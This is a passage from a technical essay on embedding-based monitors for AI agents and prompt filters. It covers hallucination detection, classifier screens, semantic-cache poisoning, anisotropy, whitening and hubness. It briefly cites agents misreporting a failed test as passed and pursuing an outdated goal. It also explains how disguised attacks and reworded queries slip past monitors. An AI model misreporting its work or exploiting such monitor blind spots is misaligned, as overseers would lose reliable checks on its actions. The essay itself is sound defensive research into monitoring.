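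The averages explain the gap between the first two rows. In Natural Questions, swapped answers had a mean score of 0.493 and faithful ones 0.110, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. In HaluEval, hallucinations had a mean of 0.332 and faithful responses 0.302, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If the HaluEval scores followed normal distributions, the gap between a random hallucination and a random faithful response would have a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of √(0.14² + 0.12²), or 0.184. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

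AUROC = Φ(0.030 / 0.184) = Φ(0.163) ≈ 0.56

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives a value indistinguishable from 1.

At the thresholds Sinha tried, the detector did worse than one would expect from the 0.56. When Sinha raised the threshold until recall fell to 81 per cent, the detector still flagged 90 per cent of faithful responses. Random guessing with the same recall would flag only 81 per cent of them. Of the hallucinations, 19 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with 10 per cent of faithful responses, so a very low distance from the source was weak evidence of an error, the opposite of what the detector assumes.

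When GPT-4o-mini was given the document and the response and asked whether the response was faithful, it caught 67 per cent of the hallucinations with a false positive rate of 7 per cent. Sinha estimates that to catch the same share, the embedding-based detector would wrongly flag about 78 per cent of faithful responses. GPT-4o-mini was tested on only 200 examples, but the difference in false positive rates is too large for sample size to explain.

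Sinha read 30 errors from each of two datasets. In HaluEval, 87 per cent were subtle rewordings or inferences that seemed to follow from the source, while in WikiBio 73 per cent involved invented facts, such as awards. Sinha infers that embeddings are less able to catch the errors of better-trained models. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in task as well as in model, and in RAGTruth the false positive rate ranged only from 86 to 89 per cent across model families.

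When an agent reports that a test passed but the tool output shows that it failed, the report is a hallucination in Sinha's sense, and the embedding distance between the two texts is likely to be just as uninformative. The contrast between swapped and real errors also matters for test design. Inserting steps from unrelated tasks to create off-task examples is equivalent to swapping answers, so a monitor that separates these examples perfectly from on-task steps may still miss an agent's own deviations.

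The false positive rates themselves do not carry over to off-task monitoring, because an off-task agent departs from its instructions rather than from a document, and sometimes it changes the subject. Embeddings register a change of subject best, as when an agent abandons a bug fix to read sports news. An agent like the one that kept its weak stocks after its goal had changed is closer to the HaluEval cases, since its text stayed on the subject throughout.

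### Training a classifier on embeddings

Cosine distance is arguably a crude way to use an embedding, because it combines all the coordinates in a fixed way, whereas a trained classifier can learn which ones matter. For example, the made-up vectors (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) are only 0.02 apart in cosine distance, but logistic regression, a simple classifier, can separate them. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total z to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With weights of 0 and 60 and a constant of 0, it gives the two vectors probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002.

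In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) used this approach to screen prompts before they reach a language model. They trained seven classifiers on 384-number embeddings, produced by a compact embedder, of 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts. Logistic regression caught 94.7 per cent of the harmful test prompts, with a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent and an AUROC of 0.984. Classifying each prompt by a vote of its five nearest labelled examples gave an AUROC of 0.969, so even distance worked well once it had examples of both classes.

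These scores probably overstate how well the method works. All the benign prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests, and all the harmful training prompts came from a collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot. A classifier can separate the two collections partly by their style, without learning much about harm.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their best classifier outside its training data, on 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame such as a research question. The classifier caught none at its default threshold of 0.25 but all 60 at 0.03, reportedly with no false alarms among 2,000 benign prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. That highest score is hard to reconcile with the classifier's 95.2 per cent precision at 0.25, which requires some benign prompts to have scored above 0.25. The researchers also found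 the lower threshold by looking at the same attack it was meant to catch.

The more basic limit is that Reflex-Guard classifies one text at a time, whereas a monitor for off-task behaviour has to judge each step against its task.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, tested classifiers on a problem of that kind. A *semantic cache* stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an earlier question's. An attacker can slightly alter a question so that the model gives a false answer, which the cache then serves to other people. One altered question was "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" Its cosine similarity to an ordinary question about Blackwell's date of death was 0.974, and the model answered with a date in 1945.

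The researchers set each method to reject 5 per cent of legitimate matches and measured how many of about 800 such attacks it blocked. The training data for the trained classifiers did not include this type of attack.

| What the method used | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two questions | 24.0% |
| A classifier on the embeddings of both questions | 61.5% |
| The same, with the embedding of the stored answer | 76.3% |
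| A classifier on three signals derived from the texts | 96.7% |

Both sides of the argument can draw on these results. Training a classifier on the pair more than doubled the share of attacks blocked, so cosine distance had left a good deal of information unused. But the classifier still missed almost two in five attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain the shortfall with a theorem from information theory. If X stands for the original texts, Z for their embeddings, and Y for whether the stored answer is valid, then

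I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; Z) measures how much Z reveals about Y. No classifier can recover from an embedding what the embedder discarded.

The theorem doesn't specify how much information an embedder discards, and a classifier's failure can't establish this either, because a better classifier or more training data might extract more. The comparison in the table is also uneven. The three text signals use the stored answer, so 76.3 per cent is a fairer comparison with 96.7 than 61.5 is, and the researchers designed those signals around the structure of the attacks. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a classifier on ready-made embeddings did worse than a method that used the original text, on a kind of attack that was not in the classifier's training data.

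False matches were also common in ordinary traffic. In a replay of 63,796 real chatbot prompts, only 15.8 per cent of the matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 were valid, meaning that most of the matched prompts needed a different answer. That cutoff is less strict than it looks, because the replay used an embedder from the e5 family, and Cao found that other members of that family gave similarities above 0.6 even to the least related sentence pairs.

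The strongest of the three text signals also uses embeddings, but of parts of a question instead of the whole. Zhang and colleagues delete pieces of the stored question, embed what remains, and check whether it moves closer to the new question. Removing "1945?" from the Blackwell example raised the similarity from 0.974 to 0.996, which exposed the added text. Deleting a piece of a genuine paraphrase usually lowers the similarity. A builder could adapt this to agents by checking whether a step moves closer to the task when one clause is removed, though each step would then need many embeddings instead of one. This would not help with the pairs that differ in a single word, because they have no extra clause to delete.

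## Anisotropy, and what whitening repairs

The embedder E5-large gives random pairs of sentences an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, although most such pairs are unrelated. This is called anisotropy, and it can harm a monitor in two ways. If all embeddings share a large common component, every distance shrinks by about the same factor, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable but preserves the order of the scores. If a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, the order can change, so an off-task step may score lower than an on-task one. Simple corrections exist, but they require a suitable sample of text, and good modern embedders often need little correction.

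### Measuring anisotropy

The usual measure is the average cosine similarity of N random pairs of texts:

S = (1/N) Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)

An average near 0 means the embeddings share no common direction, and an average near 1 means they lie in a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this average for the vectors that three early language models assign to words. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in the lower layers and almost 1 in the last. A single similarity score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word means they are nearly identical if random words average 0, but less alike than random words if random words average 0.99. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random average from each score.

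*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds another measure, the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. When every embedding has length 1, this measure is the square root of S. That is because the average of x · y over independent random pairs is μ · μ, where μ is the average embedding, so S = ‖μ‖². An S of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a value of about 0.84 on this measure.

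Unlike those two measures, IsoScore captures how evenly embeddings vary around their average. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal variance in every direction. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to every embedding leaves IsoScore unchanged but can change the average cosine a great deal. An embedder can therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

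In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured 2,000 random vectors per model and found average similarities of 0.997 for GPT-2, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.821 for BERT. Two models with contrastive training, which pulls matched texts together and pushes others apart, averaged 0.386 and 0.475. After whitening, all seven models in the study averaged 0.04 or less.

Few builders would choose any of those models as an embedder in 2026. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) covers 19 models, including several popular embedders. The table shows six of them, with the average distance calculated from the average cosine.

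| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Average distance of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.59 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.43 | 15.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 41.1% |

The last two are ordinary language models, whose internal vectors Parupudi used without further training. A threshold of 0.4 flags the average unrelated text with MiniLM but misses it with E5-large.

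Parupudi's list does not include Qwen3 Embedding or the commercial embedders from OpenAI and Google, so builders who use one of those would need to measure its anisotropy themselves. This takes only a few thousand embeddings, but the result applies only to the set-up tested. Many recent embedders read a short instruction before the text, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) found that the instruction changes the geometry. On 10,000 Wikipedia texts, the embedder gte-Qwen2 had an IsoScore of 0.078 with instructions for similarity tasks and 0.005 with instructions for classification. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found that the geometry also varies by language. In a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT, random pairs of sentences had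 an average similarity of 0.17 in English and 0.59 in Swahili, so unrelated sentences were about twice as far apart in English.

### What a shared component does to the scores

Suppose that every embedding x has length 1 and is the sum of a shared vector m and a residual e at right angles to it. Let their squared lengths be 0.7 and 0.3, which is close to the E5-large figure. For two texts x and y,

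cos(x, y) = (m + eₓ) · (m + e_y) = ‖m‖² + eₓ · e_y = 0.7 + 0.3r

where r is the cosine of the angle between the two residuals. The cross terms vanish because of the right angles. If an on-task step has r = 0.6 with the task statement and an off-task step has r = 0.1, then:

- on-task: cosine = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, distance = 0.12
- off-task: cosine = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, distance = 0.27

Without the shared component, the distances would be 0.4 and 0.9. The shared component has shrunk the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.15.

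In this model every distance equals 0.3(1 − r), so a threshold of 0.4 raises an alarm only when r is below −1/3. The monitor therefore misses even texts unrelated to the task, for which r is about 0. The published recommendation of 0.15 happens to fall between the distances of the two steps. With MiniLM, whose shared component is close to zero, the same residuals would give distances of about 0.39 and 0.88, so a threshold of 0.15 would flag both steps.

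The order of the scores does not change, because 0.3(1 − r) rises whenever 1 − r does. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. A threshold set from data also flags the same cases. Multiplying every distance by 0.3 multiplies the mean and standard deviation of the normal distances by 0.3, and the factor cancels in the z-score (d − μ)/σ that Zanbaghi and colleagues use.

Shrinking all distances by the same factor therefore cannot explain a poor AUROC. Sinha's HaluEval scores implied an AUROC of about 0.56 for telling hallucinations from faithful answers, and rescaling those distances uniformly would not change it. Real embeddings fit the model only roughly, since residuals differ in length and are not exactly at right angles to the average. But if anisotropy does cause a bad ranking, it must be through something less uniform than a shared component.

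### When a few dimensions dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such a cause. A cosine is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate how much each one contributes:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97 per cent of the average similarity. In one layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 per cent.

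They then deleted the dominant coordinates and checked how well the remaining ones reproduced the original similarities. In BERT's eleventh layer, the coordinates left after deleting just one explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in those similarities, so that one coordinate had largely determined which tokens looked alike. The dominant coordinates tended to vary with a token's position and with punctuation, and they did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way.

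Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a coordinate can be large without doing this harm. If it has nearly the same value for every text, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, as the shared vector m does. A coordinate that averages zero but varies widely barely raises the average cosine of random pairs, yet it controls which pairs look similar. A low average cosine therefore doesn't guarantee a sound ranking.

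Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, where the first depends on the length of the text and the other two depend on its subject. The task statement is long and has the embedding (4, 1, 0). A short on-task step has the embedding (1, 1, 0), and a long off-task step has (4, 0, 1).

- on-task: d = 1 − 5 / (√17 × √2) ≈ 0.14
- off-task: d = 1 − 16 / 17 ≈ 0.06

The monitor scores the off-task step as closer to the task than the on-task step, so any threshold that flags the off-task step also flags the on-task one. Removing the first coordinate makes the distances 0 and 1.

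Parupudi tested how much this matters for whole sentences by comparing cosine similarity with human ratings and labels on seven datasets. The average correlation was 0.32 for the nine models in which one coordinate holds more than 1 per cent of the variance, and 0.60 for the other ten. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values, so that a huge coordinate counts only as the largest, raised the correlation by 0.053 in the first group and had no effect in the second. How much a model gained from alternatives to cosine similarity like this one correlated at 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, but at only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs.

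E5-large shows why the two measures differ. Its unrelated pairs have an average similarity of 0.70, but no coordinate holds more than 0.2 per cent of the variance, so a monitor that uses it needs a different threshold but not a different way of ranking. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower average similarity but a much worse problem, because one coordinate holds 15 per cent of its variance. Builders who reuse a language model's internal vectors to avoid running a separate embedder risk the same problem. Contrastive training usually prevents it, but E5-Mistral had such training and still has a dominant coordinate.

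### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

In some models the cosine does not even have a unique value. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. Suppose the user is (1, 1) and two items are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the items is 0. Now halve the user's first coordinate and double the second, and do the reverse to the items:

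- user: (0.5, 2)
- items: (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5)

The predictions are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the items is now (4 − 0.25) / 4.25, or about 0.88.

In matrix form, if A and B hold the learned vectors, then for any invertible diagonal matrix D

(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

A training objective that depends only on the product ABᵀ scores all these solutions equally, so the cosine depends on which one training happens to reach. Steck and colleagues show that one common objective has this defect. Another, which penalises large user vectors and large item vectors separately, gives a unique cosine, but they leave open whether it is the best measure of meaning.

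*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the training causes the problem, not the cosine. If training requires every vector to have length 1, a rescaling like the one above would break that requirement, so the vectors can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't fix the problem, because the accidental stretching has already changed their directions.

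Bouhsine's reply covers embedders trained on cosine similarity, as most current ones are. It does not cover the main version of the original Sentence-BERT, which was trained through a small classifier. The classifier's weights could offset a rescaling of the coordinates, so the training objective left much the same freedom. The reply also does not cover the internal vectors of plain language models, where Steck and colleagues expect similar trouble but do not prove it. Even where training determines the cosine, it does so from the training pairs, which may have nothing to do with whether a step serves a task.

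### Centring, removing components and whitening

All the standard corrections begin with a sample of embeddings x₁, …, xₙ. The simplest is centring, which subtracts the sample average μ from every embedding, including the reference, before taking the cosine. In the example with the shared vector m, centring leaves only the residuals and restores the distances of 0.4 and 0.9. Centring is also one remedy for hubness, in which a few points become near neighbours of many others.

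If the sample used for centring consists of normal runs of one task, its average contains what those runs have in common, including the subject of the task. Centring then removes the information that an off-task step lacks. If the monitor also uses the average of those runs as its reference, centring turns the reference into the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine with anything is undefined. The builder has to take the centring average from a wider sample, or measure each step's distance from the average instead of the angle between them.

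Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, go a step further and delete the directions in which embeddings vary most:

1. Subtract the average μ from every embedding.
2. Find the D directions u₁, …, u_D along which the centred embeddings have the greatest variance.
3. Remove the part of each embedding that lies along them: x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ

Their rule of thumb sets D, the number of top directions to remove, to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions, which gives 4 for a 384-dimensional embedding and 41 for a 4,096-dimensional one. In their word vectors, the top two directions largely reflected how common a word is. Removing the average and the top directions improved scores on 21 sentence-similarity datasets by an average of 4 per cent.

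Whitening rescales directions instead of deleting them. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, proposed it for sentence embeddings. Treating each embedding as a row of numbers, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair.
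2. Factor the matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each.
3. Set W = UΛ^(−1/2) and replace each embedding x with (x − μ)W.
4. To save space or reduce noise, keep only the columns of W for the directions with the most variance.

The whitened sample has zero mean, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Ono and colleagues use a variant called ZCA, which multiplies W by Uᵀ to keep the whitened embeddings as close as possible to the originals. The extra factor is a rotation, which doesn't change distances or angles, so a monitor gives the same scores with either version if the builder skips step 4.

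### Distance after whitening

The ordinary straight-line distance between two whitened embeddings has a name of its own, the Mahalanobis distance between the originals. The derivation takes one line, since WWᵀ = UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ = Σ⁻¹:

‖(x − y)W‖² = (x − y) WWᵀ (x − y)ᵀ = (x − y) Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ

Mahalanobis distance measures each difference in units of the sample's own variation. Suppose normal steps have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction, which varies with their subject, and 0.02 in another. One step lies 0.2 from the average in the first direction, and a second lies 0.1 from it in the other. The first step is further away in straight-line distance, but in Mahalanobis distance it is 1 unit away and the second is 5 units away.

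The best argument for whitening in a monitor is that it could make the distance score more sensitive to negation. As Bouhsine shows, the cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is half their squared straight-line distance, so it weights all directions equally, and directions with little variance rarely affect the score. Cao hypothesized that embeddings contain negation but give it too little weight. If the embeddings of normal steps hardly vary in the direction that adding "not" moves them, whitening gives that direction more weight. But it does the same for every other direction with little variance, and most of those may be noise.

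Having many dimensions makes this worse. For normal steps in 384 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages 384. If the embeddings are roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation is √(2 × 384), or about 28. A shift of 5 standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to the squared distance, less than one standard deviation of that distance. With 20 dimensions, the average is 20 and the standard deviation about 6, so the same shift would stand out. But step 4 of the whitening procedure keeps the directions with the most variance, so it would probably discard the low-variance direction in which the shift occurred.

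Labelled examples make it possible to use whitening without accumulating noise from many directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a probe that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's internal activations. It takes the difference θ between the averages of the two classes and scores a new vector x by θᵀΣ⁻¹x. This is equivalent to whitening both θ and x, then measuring x only along the direction of θ. A monitor built this way would need examples of off-task steps as well as normal ones.

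### What the corrections gain and lose

The experiments on these corrections used words, sentences and documents, not agent trajectories, so they are indirect evidence about monitors. But their results are fairly consistent about which embedders the corrections help.

The clearest gains are on plain language models. Ono and colleagues compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word pairs, and whitening raised GPT-2's correlation from 0.263 to 0.620. On sentence pairs, from the benchmark STS-B, the results were mixed:

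| Model | Correlation before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| BERT with contrastive training | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| RoBERTa with contrastive training | 0.845 | 0.811 |

The two contrastively trained models were the most accurate before whitening. Whitening made them less accurate, but they remained far more accurate than whitened GPT-2. Replacing GPT-2 with either model improved accuracy much more than whitening GPT-2 did.

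Older results are similar. In *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), whitening raised BERT's average correlation over seven similarity datasets from 63.0 to 67.8, where 100 is perfect. LaBSE, which had been trained partly to match sentences with their translations, rose only from 71.6 to 71.7. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but all four models tested got worse on one dataset, SICK. Hämmerl and colleagues also found that their multilingual Sentence-BERT gained little or nothing from further correction.

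Removing top components follows the same pattern. When Parupudi removed the top ten directions, the average correlation for the nine models with a dominant coordinate rose from 0.324 to 0.417. For the other ten models, it fell by 0.014, presumably because their leading directions carry meaning. Removing ten random directions made little difference, which supports the view that the dominant directions were the problem.

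Whitening tends to make trained classifiers less accurate. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained simple classifiers on seven datasets, using embeddings from eight models with and without whitening. Whitening lowered average accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent with Sentence-BERT, from 84 to 77 with an OpenAI embedder, and from 81 to 66 with the language model LLaMA. The paper reports a loss in every case, but its table shows one tiny gain among the 56 comparisons.

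Whitening probably lowers classifier accuracy because it makes noisy directions as large as informative ones, and a classifier with limited training data then fits the noise. Full whitening is reversible, so it destroys no information, and a classifier could in principle adjust its weights to give the same answers as before. The size of the losses is consistent with overfitting. On one dataset of 3,777 texts, LLaMA's embeddings have more dimensions than there are texts, and accuracy dropped from 90 to 61 per cent. For a classifier-based filter like Reflex-Guard, whitening is therefore more likely to hurt than to help. A distance monitor has no weights to fit to the noise, but it also has no way to ignore it.

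Whitening does help some methods. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) sorts documents into a tree of categories, and whitening improved its search results by 24 per cent in one case, apparently because it removed correlations between coordinates. Whitening might help a detector such as ECOD for the same reason, since ECOD examines each coordinate separately. Keeping fewer dimensions can help too. In *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which used embeddings to choose training data, whitening worked best with 768 of the original 4,096 dimensions.

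### Fifty baseline runs in 384 dimensions

Someone building a monitor rarely has as much data as these researchers had. With, say, 50 normal runs and one 384-number embedding per run, centring requires estimating only 384 averages, while whitening requires estimating a covariance matrix with 73,920 distinct entries.

Fifty embeddings are too few to estimate the variance in all 384 dimensions. After centring, the 50 vectors add up to zero, so at most 49 of them are independent, and the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 49. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 335 directions. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so it would divide by zero in these.

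Ignoring the 335 empty directions avoids dividing by zero, but the monitor then misses any off-task step that differs from normal runs only in those directions. Whitening the remaining 49 directions also erases the differences in distance between runs. With three runs in two dimensions, for example, whitening always produces an equilateral triangle, because no other arrangement of three points has equal variance in every direction and no correlation. Similarly, whitening 50 runs in 49 dimensions puts all runs equally far from the average and all pairs equally far apart, even if two runs were near-copies. The standard deviation of the baseline distances is then zero, so a z-score can't be computed. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) makes the wider claim that whitening can reduce or prevent generalisation.

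The standard repair is shrinkage, which adds a small constant ε to the variance in every direction:

Σ_ε = Σ + εI

An unseen direction now has a standard deviation of √ε, so a step that deviates by 0.1 in that direction adds 0.01/ε to the squared distance. That is 10 if ε is 0.001 and 100 if ε is 0.0001, so the choice of ε can determine whether the alarm sounds. We can't use the 50 runs to choose between these values, because none of the runs varied in that direction. Testing the monitor on more normal runs would show which values cause too many false alarms, but not which values catch off-task steps. Ono and colleagues also set ε to 0.001, but only for numerical stability, since they had samples of up to 100,000 sentences.

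A builder can get more vectors by embedding steps instead of whole runs. Fifty runs of 40 steps give 2,000 embeddings, more than the 384 dimensions. But steps from the same run resemble one another, so they provide less information than 2,000 independent embeddings would. The builder can also shorten the embeddings first. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that keeping only the first quarter of the coordinates reduced accuracy very little on most tasks. Heavier cuts hurt accuracy more on search and similarity tasks, which are the closest to what a distance monitor does, than on classification.

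The remaining option is to estimate μ and Σ from a large body of other text. This solves the shortage, but the estimates may describe the wrong kind of variation. Ono and colleagues used statistics from Wikipedia and suggest that this mismatch may explain why the contrastively trained models lost accuracy on STS-B. The choice of text can matter a lot. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *USTCCTSU at SemEval-2024 Task 1*, used whitening to score how closely related Spanish sentences were. The correlation with human ratings was 0.591 without whitening, 0.638 with whitening fitted to about ten other languages, and 0.689 with whitening fitted to only Indonesian and Kinyarwanda. Narrowing the sample to those two languages improved the result slightly more than whitening itself had, and it would have been hard to predict that they would work best for Spanish.

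## Hubness and nearest-neighbour monitors

Comparing a step with the nearest normal runs avoids a weakness of the centroid, which can lie where there are no normal runs. But the comparison works only if the nearest stored run is a meaningful match. In high-dimensional data, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. This is called hubness. If a stored run is one of these points, unrelated steps can score as normal because they are close to it.

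### Counting neighbours

The *k-occurrence* of a point x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Points with very high counts are *hubs*, and points with counts at or near zero are *antihubs*. Each point has k nearest neighbours, so the counts average k, and when hubs have counts above k, other points must have counts below it.

Here are the counts for five points in a plane, with k = 1:

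| Point | Position | Nearest neighbour | N₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B, at 0.9 | 4 |
| B | (0.9, 0) | A, at 0.9 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | A, at 1 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | A, at 1 | 0 |
| E | (0, −1) | A, at 1 | 0 |

A is a hub, and C, D and E are antihubs. The usual measure of hubness for a whole dataset is the skewness of the counts:

skewness = average of (Nₖ − μ)³ / σ³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. Here μ is 1, the cubed differences are 27, 0, −1, −1 and −1, and σ is about 1.55, so the skewness is 4.8 / 3.72, or about 1.3. Symmetric counts give 0.

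### Why hubs arise

In a plane, at most five points can share a nearest neighbour if there are no ties. In 384 dimensions, a single point can be the nearest neighbour of 768 others. This happens when the others lie at distance 1 from it in both directions along every axis, because they are then at least 1.41 from each other.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, explain why hubs also appear in data that nobody arranged this way. Take random points whose 384 coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution. Their distances from the mean are nearly equal, at about 19.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7, but some points are a little closer in than others. A point at distance r from the mean has an average squared distance to the other points of

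r² + 384

The expected squared distance to another point is about 768 for a typical point and about 714 for a point two standard deviations closer to the mean. The corresponding distances are roughly 27.7 and 26.7. Distances from any one point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so the more central point has a large advantage in being a near neighbour of all the other points. Radovanović and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. In their simulations of 10,000 such points, with k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100.

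The number of coordinates overstates hubness in real data, because coordinates are often correlated. Across 50 real datasets, skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many dimensions it takes to describe the data. An embedder that returns 4,096 numbers therefore doesn't necessarily produce more hubs than one that returns 384. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres rather than the overall mean.

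These simulations used straight-line distance, and cosine distance is partly protected. For embeddings of length 1 with average μ, the average cosine distance from x to all the others is

1 − x · μ

If μ is zero, no point has an advantage, and Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they used cosine distance on normally distributed data centred at zero. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024) found something similar in search software in *Down with the Hierarchy*. As the dimension rose, searches using straight-line distance passed through a few stored vectors far more often than the rest. Searches using cosine distance showed no dramatic skew, even at 1,536 dimensions. But they counted visits during a search, which is only indirect evidence about neighbour counts.

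Hubs appear when the dot product x · μ between a text's embedding x and the average embedding μ varies from text to text, so that some texts are closer on average to all the others. Anisotropy can put μ well away from zero without creating hubs. If all embeddings share the same component and differ only at right angles to it, x · μ is the same for every text.

### What hubs do to a monitor

In the earlier example, the two normal steps are at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the off-task step at (1, 0, 0) is 0.2 from both. Suppose the store also contains a normal step at (0.96, 0, 0.28), perhaps a vague status message. This step is a hub: it is the nearest neighbour of both other normal steps, because it is 0.23 from each and they are 0.72 from each other. The off-task step is only 0.04 from the hub. Any threshold low enough to flag the off-task step would also flag the stored normal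 steps if the monitor compared each with the rest of the store.

The opposite error, a false alarm, affects isolated runs. A valid new step at (0.28, 0, −0.96) is 0.78 from its nearest stored neighbour, which exceeds a threshold of 0.4. Radovanović and colleagues argue that high dimension alone produces such "artificial" outliers. They scored uniformly random points, none of which was a real anomaly, by distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened as they added dimensions, which contradicts a common view that all points look equally anomalous in high dimensions.

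For a monitor that uses only distances, the problem is the uneven distances that give some stored runs high neighbour counts. The counts themselves are harmless because the monitor doesn't depend on which run is nearest. Filters that classify by vote, such as kNNGuard, also depend on which stored texts are nearest, so a rejected text that is a hub contributes to the votes on many harmless inputs. Radovanović and colleagues gave less weight to stored points that often appeared as neighbours of points from another class, and this improved accuracy on the six datasets they show.

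Antihubs also limit how much a builder can reduce false alarms by storing more valid runs. A new reference helps only if it is the nearest neighbour of some later step, and antihubs rarely are.

A centroid monitor is affected by the cause of hubness, although not by hubness in the strict sense, because it does not count neighbours. Its score, 1 − x · μ/‖μ‖, ranks steps in the same order as their average distance to all the stored runs, so the steps it scores as most normal are those in the central position where hubs form. As a nearest-neighbour monitor averages over more neighbours, it behaves more like a centroid monitor, and when k includes every stored run, the two rankings are identical.

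### Hubness in Sentence-BERT models

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) is the most detailed study of hubness in sentence embedders. Nielsen and Hansen trained 540 Sentence-BERT models, varying the base model, the distance used in training, the normalisation and the random seed. They also tested four published models trained on much more data. They used each model to classify newsgroup posts, news stories and Yahoo Answers questions by their nearest labelled neighbours.

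Their best correction combined two steps. The first, which they call f-norm, replaces the values of each coordinate with random draws from a standard normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then scales every embedding to length 1. The second is mutual proximity, explained below. These are the results for the published models on the newsgroup posts, with skewness measured at k = 10:

| Model | Skewness before | Skewness after | Error before | Error after |
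|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert | 7.58 | 1.89 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 11.45 | 1.88 | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| all-mpnet-base | 11.53 | 1.98 | 29.5% | 27.2% |
| all-distilroberta | 6.61 | 2.05 | 32.2% | 29.6% |

On the other two collections, skewness started at about 2 and the error rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Nielsen and Hansen suggest correcting for hubness when skewness is above 3. In their own models, the combined method reduced the error rate in every case above that threshold.

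Applying the two steps separately casts doubt on skewness as the explanation. For all-MiniLM-L12 on the newsgroup posts:

| Correction | Skewness | Places to reassign | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.45 | 35% | 32.4% |
| f-norm | 2.22 | 33% | 32.4% |
| Mutual proximity | 16.24 | 28% | 30.2% |
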